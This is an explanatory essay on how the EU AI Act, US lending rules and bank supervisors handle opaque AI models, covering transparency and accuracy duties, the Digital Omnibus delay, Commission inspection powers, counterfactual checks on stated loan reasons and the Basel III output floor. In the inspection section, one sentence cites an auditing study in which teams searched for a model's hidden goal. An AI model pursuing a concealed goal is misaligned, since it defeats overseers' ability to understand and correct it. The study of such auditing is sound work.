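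Whether the provider of an opaque model could comply depends on what "interpret" means. For example, a system might give a loan applicant a score of 0.8. If interpreting the score means knowing that about 80% of applicants with that score repay their loans, the provider can check past loans without understanding the model. If it means knowing why this applicant got 0.8 and not 0.6, the provider of a large language model would struggle to comply. The words "where applicable" make the first, less demanding meaning more likely.

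Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could explain that it refused an application because of a low score from the model and that an employee confirmed the refusal. The applicant would still not know how the model reached that score.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state how accurate their systems are and how they measured this. An opaque model can comply if it performs well enough, but the article sets no numerical thresholds. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in such details, and providers that follow the official standards will be legally presumed to comply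 with the parts of the Act those standards cover.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay gives the standards bodies more time, and there is a case for it because "appropriate" is hard to enforce without a standard. But the people these systems assess will go at least another 16 months without the protection, and nobody can yet know how well it works.

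### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. These requirements address the lack of visibility that the OECD described in 2023, at least where secrecy causes it.

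Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks. They must reduce any systemic risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties do not require developers to explain how a model arrives at a particular answer.

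Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, and the Digital Omnibus expanded that office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

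The power to examine a model is much more useful than a company's own account of it. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can request access beyond the interface customers use, including access to source code. When Marks and colleagues had teams search for a model's hidden goal, this kind of access determined whether they found it. Inspectors with good access could therefore find faults that outsiders would miss, even if they understood only small parts of the model. They would still face the same limits as the developer's own researchers and would need comparable skill. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge their effect.

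### What lenders and banks have to show

Lenders were giving reasons for their decisions long before language models existed. Under American rules, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, either at once or on request. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The OECD listed limited explainability among the risks of using generative models in finance in its 2023 paper *Generative artificial intelligence in finance*.

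A lender can use a method such as LIME to produce reasons for an opaque model's decision, but the reasons may be wrong. The lender can check them with little effort by changing the application and running the model again. For example, if the stated reason for a refusal is two missed payments, the lender can remove those payments and see whether the model approves the application. An approval would support the stated reason. Another refusal would cast doubt on it but not disprove it, because the missed payments may have mattered in combination with something else. The lender doesn't need to know the model's weights to do this, and a supervisor could require it on a sample of refusals.

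Banks also use models to estimate their own risks. In influential guidance issued in 2011, American supervisors told banks to have independent staff check that a model's design makes sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happens. A bank can monitor an opaque model and compare its predictions with outcomes, but checking its design is much harder when nobody wrote the rules it follows.

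In September 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports bank supervisors, published a paper on this conflict. The paper pointed out that the usual methods of explaining a complex model can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggested that supervisors could accept a less explainable model in return for better performance, as long as the bank manages the risks properly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, it suggested that supervisors could limit their use to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result.

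The international Basel III rules already include a floor of this kind. A bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure from which supervisors calculate required capital, below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The floor puts a hard limit on the harm an overoptimistic model can do, whether the model is a short equation or a neural network, but it also restricts a bank whose low estimate is right.

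Britain's Financial Conduct Authority relies more on observing results. In its AI Live Testing scheme, one of the topics on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, firms test AI systems under real market conditions with the regulator's support. This makes the tests more like actual use, though a trial with a few firms can reveal only fairly common failures.

The AI Act also treats credit assessment as a high-risk use, with duties that now begin in December 2027, according to the National Law Review. If a bank uses a general-purpose system such as a chatbot to score loan applicants, the law can treat the bank as the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

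The UN's scientific panel said in July 2026 that people rarely measure whether AI governance works. The EU's postponement gives supervisors a chance to do so. They could record now how often lenders' stated reasons fail the check with the missed payments, and how often loan applicants successfully appeal. They could collect the same figures after December 2027, in the EU and in similar countries without the law. If the explanations became more accurate only in the EU, that would be fairly good evidence that the law had improved them.
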